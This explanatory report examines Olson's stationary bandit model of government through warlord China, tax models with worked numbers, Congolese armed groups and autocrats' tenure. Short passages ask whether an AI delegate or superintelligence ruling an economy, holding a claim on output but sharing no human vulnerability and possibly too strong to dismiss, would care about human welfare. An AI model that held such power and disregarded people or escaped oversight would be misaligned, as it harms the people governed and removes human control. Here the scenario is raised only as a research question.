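# The Stationary Bandit: Whether a Stake in Output Gives a Ruler, or an AI, Reason to Look After People

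## The two bandits, and the difference between a ruler's income and a people's welfare

The stationary bandit is a model of government in political economy, the field that studies politics with the tools of economics. In the model, a ruler is a thief who has settled in a territory, where he keeps other thieves out and takes a regular share of what people produce as a tax. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry and moves on, so he has no interest in what anyone produces after he has gone. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the American economist Mancur Olson (1993) used the two bandits to explain why even a wholly selfish ruler may keep the peace and pay for things his subjects need. If he has a lasting claim on their income, he loses when it falls. People have recently begun to apply the model to artificial intelligence (AI), because an AI with authority over an economy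 might have the same kind of claim. It matters whether that claim would give the AI any reason to care how people live.

Olson traced his interest in the subject to a remark he read as a student. The political scientist Edward Banfield had lived for some months in a poor village in southern Italy and in 1958 published a study of it, *The Moral Basis of a Backward Society*. One villager, a monarchist, told him that no form of government was better than monarchy, because under it the country belongs to the king. The man said, "Like the owner of a house, when the wiring is wrong, he fixes it." Olson was a convinced democrat and disliked the conclusion, but he could not deny that the owner of a country would have a reason to keep his property productive. By his own account, he worked out how much of the villager's argument was right only shortly before the 1993 article.

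Banfield and his wife Laura, who helped him with the book, blamed the village's poverty on its culture. According to AEI's *The Independent Mind of Edward Banfield*, the villagers were reluctant to cooperate with anyone outside their own families, which the Banfields attributed to a high death rate, a defective system of land ownership and the absence of extended families. Scholars in Italy and elsewhere have argued over that diagnosis ever since, and Ferragina's *The Never-Ending Debate About The Moral Basis of a Backward Society* reviews their main criticisms. Whether or not the diagnosis explains the poverty, it makes the monarchist easier to understand, because where neighbours won't join together to mend something, a man who owns the whole place may look like the only person who will.

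### The warlord and White Wolf

Olson found the answer by chance in a biography of a Chinese general. In the 1920s warlords controlled much of China. Each led an armed band, conquered some territory, appointed himself its lord, taxed the inhabitants heavily and kept much of the money. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was known for using his army against bandits, and in particular for defeating the fairly large army of a roving bandit called White Wolf. Most people in Feng's domain apparently much preferred him to the roving bandits. This puzzled Olson, because a warlord had no more right to the money than a bandit did and took it from the same people year after year, while a roving bandit took it and left.

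A farmer who expects bandits to take his whole harvest will not sow a second field, because the seed and labour would be wasted. Society therefore loses both the goods that bandits steal and the goods that people don't bother to produce. The bandits suffer too, because they find very little worth stealing. It would not help if one of them held back, because the next gang would take whatever he left.

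A thief who settles and drives the other thieves out can benefit from what he leaves the farmer, because both will still be there next year. If he takes a known part of the harvest and no more, the farmer has a reason to sow, and may also save, buy tools and plant trees, all of which enlarge later harvests and later taxes. Part of a large harvest can be worth more to the thief than the whole of a tiny one. He also has a reason to forbid murder and maiming, since a dead subject pays nothing, and to spend some of the proceeds on public goods, such as order or flood defence, that serve everyone at once and that few people would pay for alone. Olson called this "the first blessing of the invisible hand", after Adam Smith's phrase for how self-interest in a market can serve other people. He remarked that the bandit then puts on a crown and may claim to rule by divine right.

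People might provide order for themselves without a bandit, and Olson thought that small groups do. A band of hunters and gatherers normally has 50 to 100 members, so each of its few families gets a noticeable share of the benefit of peace and can see whether the others are keeping to the agreement. In a society of a million, a person who works for the common peace does all of that work himself but receives about a millionth of the gain, so people have almost no reason to do it. Olson concluded that large societies got their governments from whoever could organise the most violence, and he knew of no large society whose members had established order by agreement.

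Olson added that a claim on people's production is worth having only where they produce more than it takes to keep and control them. Hunters and gatherers had little or no reason to conquer one another or keep slaves, because a captive could not produce enough beyond his own subsistence to make guarding him worthwhile. With agriculture, people could produce enough to make conquest worthwhile.

### How well the example holds

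Feng was a poor example of a stationary bandit. Yu, Chen and Lai (2017) point out in *The Demand and Supply of Protection* that he fought White Wolf in 1914, several years before he became a warlord. He was then an officer under a division commander in the Peking government's army. By Feng's own account, his troops fired 200,000 rounds in one battle with White Wolf and caused 200 casualties. Afterwards he moved so often that his force was nicknamed the Flying Army, and he seldom held a place long enough to tax it much. In 1921 he was stationed in the town of Hsinyang without any local office or source of revenue, and he had trouble feeding his men. When he learned that a train carrying government money was due to pass through, he had his soldiers stop it and take the cash. This last story comes from James Sheridan's biography of Feng, where Olson also found his example.

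People do seem to have liked Feng. In 1923 an American-owned English-language weekly polled its public on who should be China's next president, and he came second, 98 votes behind the revolutionary leader Sun Yat-sen. But he may have been popular for many reasons, and the poll doesn't show that his subjects valued him as a thief with a long-term interest in their harvests.

The rest of the warlord period supports the theory a little more than its critics allow. According to Yu and colleagues, historians tend to agree that the warlords did economic harm on the whole, and taxes and military spending generally rose through the period. They give Manchuria as the exception, which industrialised rapidly for part of Chang Tso-lin's reign. They also report that most warlords moved about a good deal, but Chang and Yen Hsi-shan did not. So the only warlord under whom they record real growth was one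 of the two who stayed in one place, roughly as Olson would have expected. This is a single case, and Yu and colleagues do not draw the connection themselves.

Olson also observed that from the empire of Akkad in ancient Mesopotamia to the France of Louis XVI, most people lived under autocrats who taxed as much as they could, and civilisation still advanced. This is true, but it does not show that autocracy caused the advance. In a note he conceded that many of the more remarkable advances took place in societies at least partly free of autocracy, among them ancient Athens, the Roman Republic, the city-states of northern Italy and the seventeenth-century Netherlands.

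The economist Tyler Cowen has a different doubt, about motive. In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), he objects that much of the argument treats the settled thief as something close to a profit-maximising business, and he names Stalin and Mao as real-world stationary bandits. Olson had anticipated part of this objection. He called rational self-interest a "caricature assumption", too simple to do justice to real people, and defended it partly on the ground that he assumed the same of democratic politicians, so that neither kind of government got the benefit of better motives. That is a fair defence of the comparison with democracy, but it leaves open how many actual rulers have cared about revenue as steadily as the model requires, which is a question for the historical record.

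### Encompassing interest

Olson had worked out the central idea a decade earlier in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), a book about lobbies, trade unions and cartels. He blamed slow growth in some rich democracies on the steady accumulation of organisations that fight over shares of income. Such an organisation usually represents a small part of society, so when it wins a subsidy or a tariff, its members receive all of the benefit and bear only a small part of the damage to the economy. Resources' *Why Both the Right and the Left Have Failed* gives a condensed version of the argument, in which Olson compared these groups to wrestlers fighting over the contents of a china shop, who break more than they carry away.

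In a few places, including Scandinavia and West Germany, Olson found organisations so large that their members bore much of any loss they caused, which gave them a reason to limit the damage. He called a stake of this size an encompassing interest, meaning a share of a society's income large enough that its holder gains or loses noticeably when that income changes. Organisations have this kind of interest to different degrees, from next to none for a trade association in one small industry to quite a lot for a labour federation covering half the workforce.

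A dictator who can tax everybody has an encompassing interest in the whole country, and to that extent he has better reason to care about its prosperity than a lobby in a democracy does. Olson was not recommending dictatorship. He thought the villager's comparison was right about repairs but badly misleading about everything else, because a king is like the owner of all the country's wealth, including its people's capacity to work, and can charge them accordingly.

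### What the owner of the house has to lose

Output means the goods and services that a society produces, which a ruler can tax or take. Welfare, or flourishing, means how well people's lives go, including their health, freedom and leisure, whether or not these raise output. The two often move together, since hungry and frightened people work badly. But if everyone in a country worked a day less each week and spent it with their children, output would probably fall and people might well be better off. Only the fall in output would affect a ruler who lives on taxes. In the 1993 article Olson wrote mostly about income, but he once described a society's "income and welfare" growing together, as they would in the case he was discussing, where a ruler spends more on public goods.

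The villager did not say whether the owner of the house lives in it, and that may matter. An owner who lives there will fix bad wiring because a fire would endanger him and his family too. A landlord in another city risks only the rent and the building. The tenants may also be free to leave or to vote the owner off the management committee, and then he has to consider what they want even if the wiring would never cost him money. A ruler can have any one of these three ties to the ruled without the others.

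A ruler with a claim on output receives part of what people produce, as a landlord collects rent. A ruler with shared vulnerability suffers the same harms as the people he rules, like an owner who lives in his own building. A king who drinks from the city's river has a reason to keep it clean even if dirty water never lowers his tax receipts. A ruler who depends on consent needs people to go on accepting his rule, whether by voting for him, obeying his officials, serving in his army or staying in his territory.

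Olson's argument rests only on the ruler's claim on output, not on shared vulnerability. He considered consent but set it aside, since he thought people would not overthrow an autocrat merely because they would be better off without him. Each rebel would run the full risk but get only a tiny part of the benefit, and the same problem keeps a large population from organising its own police. He wrote that determined autocrats from the first pharaohs to Saddam Hussein had survived while inflicting terrible suffering, and that those who fell usually did so for other reasons, such as a quarrel over the succession.

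Yu and colleagues disagree, again citing the warlords. A general's soldiers often came from his own province and expected him to look after them, and he would soon lose power if he did not. Yuan Shikai, who headed the Peking government during the campaign against White Wolf, had to retreat when he faced demonstrations, hostile newspapers and dissension in his own army. Yu and colleagues think peasants also had a say because they could commit themselves to whichever protector offered the best terms. On the whole, I think the two positions differ more about peasants than about soldiers.

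An army is already organised, so the difficulty of getting a million strangers to act together hardly applies to it. Olson's reasoning is consistent with a ruler depending on his soldiers.

The rulers in these examples were all human. They could catch their subjects' diseases, they needed other people to fight and collect taxes for them, and they usually had children who would live in the country after them. When one of them governed tolerably well, it is hard to tell how much was due to his interest in tax revenue and how much to the rest of his situation.

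With an AI, a ruler's income could be separated much more completely from people's welfare. Two kinds of AI system matter here. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly every task. An AI delegate is an AI system that people have authorised to decide on their behalf, for instance over a budget, a company or a whole economy. A delegate may or may not be a superintelligence, and it can hold power without outwitting anyone. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) applies Olson's reasoning to a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight and wants only resources for its own ends.

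Either kind of system could have a claim on output. It might receive a share of what people produce, or pursue a goal that needs a steady supply of their goods. It would not go hungry in a famine or fall ill in an epidemic, and it could run in a cooled building through a heat wave that killed thousands of people outside. Some harms, such as a long power cut, would affect both the system and people, but they would share far fewer harms than a king and his subjects do. The role of consent is less clear, because people who appoint a delegate may be able to dismiss it, at least at first, while Thompson's harder cases concern a system too strong for anyone to punish.

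The villager trusted his king to look after the country the way an owner fixes the wiring in his own house. An AI might own a share of everything a country produces but have no body that could be harmed by conditions there. Would it have reason to care whether the people were healthy, free and rested, or only whether they were working?

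## How a claim on output limits a ruler's taking and pays for public goods

A ruler who lives on taxes has to decide how much to tax and how much to spend on public goods, much as a landlord decides how much rent to charge and how much to spend on repairs. The villager who admired monarchy had thought only about the spending. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) models both decisions mathematically. Its autocrat can hold his territory, is indifferent to his subjects, and wants as much money as possible left over after paying for public goods.

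### The tax rate

A ruler collects nothing at a tax rate of zero and next to nothing at 100%, because a 100% tax leaves nobody a reason to produce. Receipts peak at some rate in between, and a selfish ruler charges that rate. Olson credited this observation to the economist Joseph Schumpeter and to the historian Ibn Khaldun, who wrote long before Schumpeter.

In Olson's example, the ruler's revenue peaks at a tax rate of one-third. Collecting one more dollar at that point discourages enough work and investment to reduce national income by three dollars. Because the ruler receives a third of national income, he loses the dollar he gained and has no reason to raise the rate further.

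This limit gives the ruler's subjects little protection. They pay taxes so high that any increase would leave even the ruler worse off, and Olson thought the Bourbon kings of France, the Habsburg kings of Spain and the later Roman emperors had all taxed about as much as they could. He still objected to calling such a state a predator, because he saw the ruler as more like a rancher, who makes sure his cattle have protection and water, than a wolf, which does nothing for the elk.

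### The reciprocal rule

Write Y for national income, G for spending on public goods and t for the tax rate. The ruler collects tY and keeps tY − G. When he spends one more unit on public goods, national income rises by some amount and he receives the fraction t of it. He goes on spending as long as that fraction covers the unit he has paid out, so he stops when

t × (extra income from the last unit of G) = 1.

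The last unit he spends therefore raises national income by 1/t. Azfar and McGuire, in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship Over Democracy*, give this as one of the two conditions for the autocrat's best choice. The other is that he sets the tax rate where receipts peak, so a small change in the rate brings in neither more nor less.

The same reasoning applies to anyone who receives a share s of extra income, from taxes or any other source. A ruler with such a share follows the reciprocal rule, spending on public goods until the last unit spent raises the country's income by 1/s. With a share of one-third, he stops when the last unit raises income by three. If a flood wall costs 1 and would raise income by 2.5, he doesn't build it, because he would receive only 0.83 of the 2.5, even though the country as a whole would be 1.5 better off.

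Olson applied the rule to taking as well as to spending. A typical lobby in the United States represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity, so it has no reason to stop asking for favours until they cost society at least a hundred times what the lobby wins. A king who receives a third of the country's output does far less damage for each dollar he takes.

### A worked example

The following example, with made-up numbers, is this report's own. Suppose that a society with G units of public goods could produce an income of 20√G if taxes discouraged nobody. With no public goods it produces nothing, with 4 units it could produce 40, and with 9 units it could produce 60, so each further unit adds less than the one before. Taxes do discourage people, and a tax rate of t leaves only the fraction 1 − t of this potential income produced. Actual income is then

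Y = (1 − t) × 20√G.

The autocrat collects the fraction t of that, or t(1 − t) × 20√G. The product t(1 − t) is largest at a tax rate of 50%, where it is 0.25, compared with 0.24 at 40% or 60%, so he charges 50% however much he spends on public goods.

At that rate his receipts are 5√G and he keeps 5√G − G. If he spends 4, he collects 10 and keeps 6. If he spends 9, he collects 15 and again keeps 6. The best choice lies between 4 and 9, where one more unit of spending adds one unit to his receipts. The added receipts are 5/(2√G), which equals 1 when √G is 2.5, so he spends 6.25 and keeps 6.25.

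Income is 0.5 × 20 × 2.5 = 25, of which the subjects keep 12.5. At this tax rate, income is 10√G, so the last unit of spending adds 10/(2 × 2.5) = 2 to it. This is the reciprocal of the ruler's share of one half, so the reciprocal rule holds.

### A ruling group that also earns a living

Now suppose a group controls the government and also earns a fifth of the country's income. It collects taxes as the autocrat did, but it also keeps a fifth of whatever income is left after tax. When heavy taxes shrink the economy, the group loses both tax revenue and earnings of its own.

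Its share of national income from the two sources together is

s = t + (1 − t)/5.

The group wants the tax rate that maximizes s(1 − t), which equals 0.2 + 0.6t − 0.8t². That rate is t = 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%. The group's share is then 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.5, and its income before paying for public goods is 0.5 × 0.625 × 20√G = 6.25√G. After paying for them, it has 6.25√G − G, which is largest when √G is 3.125, so it spends 9.77 on public goods.

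National income is 0.625 × 20 × 3.125 = 39.06. The group gets 9.77, half from surplus taxes and half from its own earnings. If it had charged the autocrat's 50%, it could have got no more than 9. The people outside the group keep a total of 19.53, compared with 10 under the autocrat. This improvement comes entirely from the group's concern for its own wages.

Olson illustrated the same point in dollars. At a tax rate of one-third, collecting the last dollar of tax reduces the country's income by three dollars. An autocrat loses one dollar of tax revenue from that reduction and breaks even. A majority that earns a third of the country's income loses that dollar of revenue and a dollar of its own earnings, so it would gain by lowering the tax rate.

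If the group earns exactly a third, the same steps give a tax rate of 25%, public goods of 14.06 and an income of 56.25. A quarter of 56.25 is 14.06, so the taxes cover the public goods and leave nothing for the group to give itself. A group with a larger share would like to tax even less, but taxes must still pay for the public goods. It therefore taxes only to fund them, at the rate that leaves people the most income. People then keep 400t(1 − t)³, which is highest at a rate of 25%. It is 42.19 at that rate, 40.96 at 20% and 41.16 at 30%.

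| Who rules | Tax rate | Public goods | National income | Surplus taken by the ruler | Left to earners after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An autocrat who earns nothing himself | 50% | 6.25 | 25 | 6.25 | 12.5 |
| A group earning a fifth of income | 37.5% | 9.77 | 39.06 | 4.88 | 24.41 |
| A group earning a third or more | 25% | 14.06 | 56.25 | 0 | 42.19 |

McGuire and Olson called a group of the last kind a super-encompassing interest. It earns so much of society's income itself that it gains nothing by redistributing to itself, and they proved that it provides an ideal level of public goods. Azfar and McGuire point out that such a group treats the powerless people outside it as well as it treats its own members. The threshold is a third only with these made-up numbers. In general, it depends on how much taxes discourage people and how much public goods help them.

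The group's good treatment of outsiders depends on a flat tax that falls on everyone alike. If the group could tax outsiders alone, and the tax discouraged only their work, it would again charge them 50%, no matter how much it earned itself. The ideal is also only the best outcome possible when taxes discourage work. With a tax that discouraged nobody, this society would do best to spend 100 on public goods and would earn 200.

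In all three rows, spending on public goods is a quarter of national income. The share is constant because of the particular production function used here, a square root. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, explains that with production of this general type, a selfish government and a benevolent one devote the same share of income to public investment, though the amounts may differ greatly.

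He also let people choose between work and leisure. An autocrat's heavy taxes may then shrink the tax base so much that he spends more on public goods than a benevolent ruler would, to recover some of it. The autocrat's economy may even be more productive. His subjects are still worse off, because the benevolent ruler in the model chooses whatever is best for them.

Azfar and McGuire prove that, in their model, if subjects set up a local government with power to tax and spend to make up for a grasping ruler, it would choose to do neither. In the example, suppose the autocrat has set his 50% tax and spent 6.25 on public goods, and a local democracy adds a 10% tax and spends it all on more public goods. National income falls from 25 to about 23.5, and people keep about 9.4 instead of 12.5. The autocrat has already pushed taxes so high that a further tax reduces people's income by more than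 the extra public goods raise it.

Azfar and McGuire offer this as a warning to reformers who hope to rescue minorities from an extractive central government by giving them local democracy. The autocrat gains nothing by moving first and hoping the local government will add to what he provides, because he can do anything it could do. The result depends on the local tax discouraging work as much as the autocrat's does, so a village that built its own flood wall with volunteers might do better.

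### Whether democracies take less

Evidence from actual budgets goes against the prediction that a majority taxes less than an autocrat. In *An Olsonian puzzle*, the economist Eli Dourado compared government spending in 162 countries with an index of democracy and found that more democratic countries had larger public sectors. He estimated that, in a country of average wealth, a completely autocratic government would spend about 24.5% of national income and a completely democratic one about 37.5%. The pattern held when he used tax burdens instead of spending, and when he allowed for income per person.

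Olson had partly guarded against this. In the 1993 article he warned against concluding that democracies necessarily redistribute less than dictatorships. His proof concerns a majority that acts as one, and many real governments answer to small parties and lobbies with no noticeable stake in the whole economy. This defence is reasonable, but if a democracy that takes less confirms the theory and one that takes more is explained by its lobbies, then the size of government can't count as evidence against the theory.

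Official budgets may also be a poor measure of what autocrats take. Olson assumed for simplicity that a ruler gets all his receipts from explicit taxes, but a real ruler may own the mines or sell monopolies to his friends. Some rulers would like to tax more but can't. Acemoglu (2005), in *Politics and Economics in Weak and Strong States*, notes that many less developed countries have states too weak to tax and regulate their economies. Democracies also spend a lot on things voters want for their own sake, such as pensions, and the model leaves out spending that doesn't raise output. These points help explain Dourado's figures, but none of them shows that majorities take less.

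Dourado (2016) later gave his own explanation in *Metapolitical Explorations*. He started from a study by Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin, who found that democracies and dictatorships had similar welfare and education policies once they allowed for economic and demographic differences. He inferred that something more basic than voting rules must restrain both. In his model, people whom the ruling coalition exploits can always offer some of its members a better deal to change sides. Whether the coalition is a junta or an elected party, its members would rather take less than risk losing their places in an upheaval.

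If Dourado is right, some of the moderation that Olson attributed to a ruler's stake in output comes from the threat of desertion. A ruler restrained this way is closer to depending on consent, and the threat would restrain only a ruler who needs supporters and could lose them.

Neither the budgets nor Dourado's alternative has much bearing on Olson's original comparison between a thief who settles and one who moves on. Testing that comparison would require places where armed men could do either, and an outside event that suddenly made settling more profitable.

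### Armed groups at the mines of eastern Congo

The government of the Democratic Republic of the Congo lost direct control of much of the east of the country in the 1990s. Armed groups moved in, and some came to closely resemble governments. One of these, a faction of the Nduma Defence of Congo, had 2,377 fighters and administrators and controlled 108 villages in September 2017. It had an anthem, took a census of the villagers, and punished theft, sexual offences and tax evasion. It charged each adult a monthly poll tax, for which it issued tokens much as the Belgian colonial state had done. It also held monopolies on beer, spirits and cigarettes, and charged businesses a 10% turnover tax, a rate it had set to compete with the Congolese state's.

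In *On the Origins of the State* (2018, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020), Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra used this region to study when armed groups settle. Nobody had kept records, so his surveyors rebuilt the history of 239 villages and their 411 mining sites, year by year from 1995. They spent a week in each village, interviewed six to eight households in private, and trained local elders and miners to compile a separate history. At the end of the week they went through the two accounts together and corrected them.

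The mines produce coltan and gold, and coltan is much easier to tax. Coltan, an ore used in electronics, is bulky. A miner digs about 20 kilograms of it a day, porters carry it out in sacks, and anyone with a roadblock can inspect and tax it. A gold miner finds between a tenth of a gram and ten grams a day and can easily hide it, sometimes by swallowing it. A high price for coltan should therefore tempt armed men to settle at the mine, but a high price for gold gives them little reason to, because they can't see what the miners have found.

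Both prices rose for reasons unrelated to Congolese armed groups. In 2000 Sony announced the PlayStation 2, whose components needed coltan, and speculation pushed coltan's price from $90 to $590 a kilogram before it collapsed at the end of the year. Gold rose steeply after 2006 as investors looked for safe assets, and by 2012 it cost up to six times as much as before the boom.

Sánchez de la Sierra compared places that had each mineral with places that did not as its US price changed. He controlled for permanent differences between places and for anything that affected the whole region in a given year. His estimates are for a one-unit rise in the logarithm of the price, which means a price about 2.7 times as high if he used natural logarithms, as economists usually do.

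A rise of that size in the coltan price made an armed group 7 percentage points more likely to hold a monopoly of force at a coltan mine, 6 points more likely to tax the ore on its way out, and 6 points more likely to provide security. The effect was concentrated at mines near an airstrip, from which traders flew the coltan out. Settled groups did not leave as soon as the price fell, and coltan mines took three to six years to return to the level of other places.

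The gold price had no clear effect on whether groups settled at the mines. But in the villages where miners' families lived and spent the money, often many hours' walk away, a price rise of the same size made a settled group 12 percentage points more likely and security 15 percentage points more likely. These groups taxed the food market, and they were 7 percentage points more likely to run a tax administration. When coltan became more valuable, tax offices and courts each became about 5 percentage points less likely in the villages attached to coltan mines. The groups could tax sacks of ore at a roadblock, so they had less use for an administration that kept track of people.

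Consistent with Olson's theory, armed men settled and offered protection when there was something worth taxing. The evidence adds that they offered it where they could collect the tax. Settling was also violent, because groups fought each other for the mines. The share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points in 2000, compared with 25 points in gold areas.

### What the villagers got

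Sánchez de la Sierra measured welfare by combining three things people could reliably remember: households' cattle purchases, the number of weddings in the village (which are expensive there), and the number of people who moved in. He counted cattle purchases only for households that had settled before 2000, so that newcomers would not distort the figures.

He divided the settled groups into types. Villagers had formed militias to defend themselves, and some of these had grown into regional militias that held other villages. Units of the Congolese army ran protection rackets for private profit. External groups accounted for 37% of the 615 episodes in which a group held a village, and most were parts of larger organisations that represented foreign ethnic interests.

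Welfare was 0.24 standard deviations higher in years when a militia held the village, and 0.32 higher when an army unit did. (A standard deviation measures how far observations typically lie from the average.) Under an external group, welfare was no higher than with no settled group, and there were fewer weddings.

Armed groups may have chosen villages that were about to prosper, so he also used the 2003 peace agreement, under which the main armed groups promised to withdraw. Comparing the villages they left with villages that had no settled group in 2002, he estimated that a militia had raised welfare by 0.71 standard deviations. For the external group that signed the agreement, the estimate was 0.25, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This method works only if the departures were the sole reason the agreement affected the two sets of villages differently. That is a strong assumption,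 because the agreement ended a war and could have affected them differently in other ways.

External groups had at least as large a stake in output as the others. They charged a poll tax in 80% of the years they held a village, while army units did so in 46%. At the mines they provided security in 62% of years, about as often as everyone else. But in the villages they provided it in only 29% of years, against 59% for village militias and 72% for the army.

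Sánchez de la Sierra explains the difference in welfare by the groups' aims. The armed actor in his model cares about both revenue and the population, in proportions that vary. A stake in output is enough to make him tax and protect the villagers, but it doesn't guarantee that they end up better off, because their welfare also depends on how much he cares about them. The more he cares, the better they do.

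His data complicate that explanation. Regional militias account for the gain under militias, and the estimates for village militias are not statistically significant. Yet in the villages where the surveyors asked, people considered regional militias legitimate in only 20% of episodes, about the same as external groups, and regional militias provided security in villages just as rarely. It is hard to see them as the groups that cared most. Regional militias were associated with more cattle and weddings, but the study does not establish why.

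The welfare measure is also narrow. It leaves out health and freedom, and villagers can buy cattle under a group they fear. The surveyors did record 931 attacks on villages, 60% of them by external groups, and 61% of the external groups' attacks involved killing. Most attackers, whatever their type, did not hold the village they attacked, although some held villages elsewhere. Olson would have expected this, since a group has no stake in a place it doesn't tax.

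*Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term* (Millemaci, 2025) argues that rapid national growth in some autocracies is likely to come mainly from the regime's self-interest and much less from differences in benevolence. This can be consistent with Sánchez de la Sierra's seemingly opposite conclusion, which is about how villagers fared rather than about growth. Self-interest may be enough for a ruler to make an economy grow, but the ruler may need some other motive or constraint before the people in it gain much.

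*Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, a later study of the same region by Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, shows how much villagers' safety could depend on the rebels' ability to tax them. When a military operation by the Congolese state stopped the rebels from collecting taxes, they turned to plundering the people they had been taxing.

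## What a long time horizon does and does not guarantee

The Congolese rebels plundered villagers once they could no longer tax them. A ruler who still holds his territory but doubts that he will hold it next year may have much the same reason to plunder, because whatever he leaves people may only enrich his successor. Olson's argument therefore depends on the ruler having a long time horizon.

### When a ruler seizes an asset

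Economists describe patience with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit received next year. A ruler with a discount factor of 0.95 values a tax payment of 8 next year at 7.6, and the same payment a year later at 7.22. If an asset pays him T in tax every year, starting now, and his discount factor is d, all the payments together are worth

T + dT + d²T + … = T/(1 − d).

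Under Olson's rule, a ruler gains from seizing an asset when it is worth more than the discounted value of the taxes he expects from it. Suppose a mill is worth 100 and yields 8 in tax each year. At a discount factor of 0.95, the taxes are worth 8/0.05, or 160, so he leaves the mill alone. At 0.90 they are worth 80, so he seizes it. The threshold is 0.92, where the taxes are worth 100, the same as the mill.

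A ruler's discount factor depends partly on how safe he is. Suppose he would value next year's income at 0.95 of this year's if he were sure to collect it, but he has a 5% chance each year of losing power. He then values next year's tax at 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, of this year's. At that rate the mill's taxes are worth 82 to him, so he takes the mill.

The calculation covers one mill and ignores the owners of everything else. When they hear of the seizure, they will invest less, and the ruler's later tax receipts will fall. For a patient ruler this may be the main deterrent. If he could run the mill as well as its owner does, he would always prefer all of its income to a share, and only the effect on other people's investment would stop him from seizing it. But the lost tax revenue comes mostly in later years, so an impatient ruler gives it little weight.

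A ruler with a short horizon also gains by refusing to repay his debts, neglecting to enforce long-term contracts and printing money to spend. Olson thought that a ruler with no reason to consider future output would be a roving bandit again. War can shorten a ruler's horizon even if he is sure to survive it, since he may not know which territory he will hold afterwards. Olson therefore expected settled rule to do most good where frontiers were easy to defend. He cited the anthropologist Robert Carneiro, who had found that the earliest states arose mainly on farmland surrounded by deserts, mountains or coasts.

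### Heirs and promises

A king with a discount factor of 0.95 would have to collect 8 a year for twenty years before the taxes were worth more than the mill, so an old king without an heir may gain more by seizing the mill. A king who cares about his son's income as much as his own counts the taxes his son will collect and leaves the mill alone. Olson thought the benefits of a ruler's long horizon gave subjects a sincere reason to say "long live the king" and helped explain why so many people had favoured dynasties, although a king's son is almost never the most talented person for the job.

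Dynasties may also prevent fights over the succession. An absolute ruler can't give anyone else the power to choose his successor, because whoever could install a new ruler could also remove the present one. So when he dies, nobody has the authority to decide who comes next. If everyone expects his son to inherit, there is less to fight about, and people can plan beyond the present reign.

A patient ruler gains when his subjects believe their property is safe, so he has good reason to promise never to take it. But nobody can hold him to the promise. If a judge could, the ruler would no longer be absolute. Even if he is sincere now, his subjects know he may change his mind when he faces a revolt or loses his heir.

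These doubts discourage investment even if he never seizes anything. Someone who puts the chance of confiscation at 5% a year will value a mill's income twenty years from now at nearly two-thirds less than if it were safe, and may not build the mill. Olson admitted that his model was somewhat too optimistic for this reason. He had assumed that the ruler planned indefinitely far ahead and that his subjects believed he did.

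Elected leaders often have even shorter time horizons than dictators, and Olson accepted that democracies lose a good deal as a result. But in a secure democracy, courts protect property whoever is in office, and people set up trusts for their great-grandchildren. Olson knew of no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who had all respected their subjects' property and contracts. He thought rapid growth under a capable dictator lasted for one or two reigns.

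### Length of rule and the safety of property

If Olson was right, property should become safer the longer an autocrat stays in power. In a democracy, its safety should depend on the age of the system rather than on how long the current leader has been in office. Clague, Keefer and colleagues, including Olson, tested these predictions in *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (1996), using data from 1969 to 1990.

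The study used six measures of how safe property and contracts were. One was the share of a country's money that people kept in banks, since people who trust neither banks nor courts prefer cash. Two were ratings by firms that advised foreign investors, and another was bankers' ratings of the risk that the government would default on its debts. The last two were inflation and how much more foreign currency cost on the black market than at the official rate.

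Nobody can observe how long a ruler expects to last, so the study used the time he had already been in power. It checked this measure against records of coups from 1948 to 1982. An autocrat had a 32% chance of facing a coup attempt in his first year and a 20% chance in his second, but the chance was below 10% in most years after the sixth. The study used the logarithm of his time in power, which gives the early years the most weight.

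The most demanding test compared each country with itself over time, allowing for income per person and for anything that affected all countries in the same year. The longer an autocrat ruled, the safer property became, significantly so on five of the six measures, all except bankers' ratings. The gains were modest. Between a ruler's second and twenty-fifth years, the share of money in banks rose by 3.4 percentage points. One firm's rating rose by about 1.5 points on a scale of 16, and the other's by 1.3 on a scale of 50.

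They then counted the time that a ruling family or party had held power, as long as it passed power on peacefully. By this measure, both firms' ratings improved more, by 2.5 and 2.1 points, and bankers' ratings rose by 4.3 points on a 100-point scale. This is the closest the study comes to testing Olson's view of dynasties, and the result supports it.

Time in power mattered much less for rulers who shared some of their power. Among autocrats with a partly effective legislature, only the share of money in banks rose significantly with tenure, and among elected leaders only bankers' ratings did. This roughly fits the idea that a ruler's patience protects property only where nothing else does.

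The results for the age of democracies are more mixed. Clague and colleagues found that property was safer in older democracies when they compared countries. For a country with an income of $2,500 a head, they predicted that a new democracy would do worse than a new autocrat on four of the six measures, but that after 25 years a democracy would do better than an autocrat on four. Within countries, however, property seemed to become less safe as a democracy aged. They attributed this mainly to Chile, Uruguay and Turkey, where reforming autocrats had interrupted long democracies and improved property rights before elections returned. Leaving those countries out greatly weakened the finding for two of the measures.

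An autocrat might also last longer because he protects property, which would reverse the cause. To test this, Clague and colleagues replaced a ruler's time in power with its value a year earlier or a year later. If good policy lengthened his rule, the later value should fit better, but neither clearly did. I don't find this very reassuring, because a ruler's time in power is almost the same from one year to the next. Their comparison with elected leaders is a better argument. Elected leaders' survival should depend more on their policies than an autocrat's does, but their time in office was less closely related to property rights.

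Their measures also concern property owners and lenders. A country can have reliable banks and satisfied foreign investors while most of its people remain poor and overtaxed. The sample left out most communist countries, which matters for the next objection.

### Rulers who want power more than revenue

In the Marginal Revolution post, Cowen suggests that Stalin and Mao may have been maximising their personal power, or something even more idiosyncratic. A long horizon makes a ruler care about what he will have in later years, but it doesn't make him want revenue.

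Olson recognised part of this when he wrote that the pyramids, Versailles and Imelda Marcos's three thousand pairs of shoes were expensive, but that most of the social cost of autocrats came from their appetite for military power, international prestige and larger territories. Satisfying the Soviet Union's dictators took a large share of the country's output.

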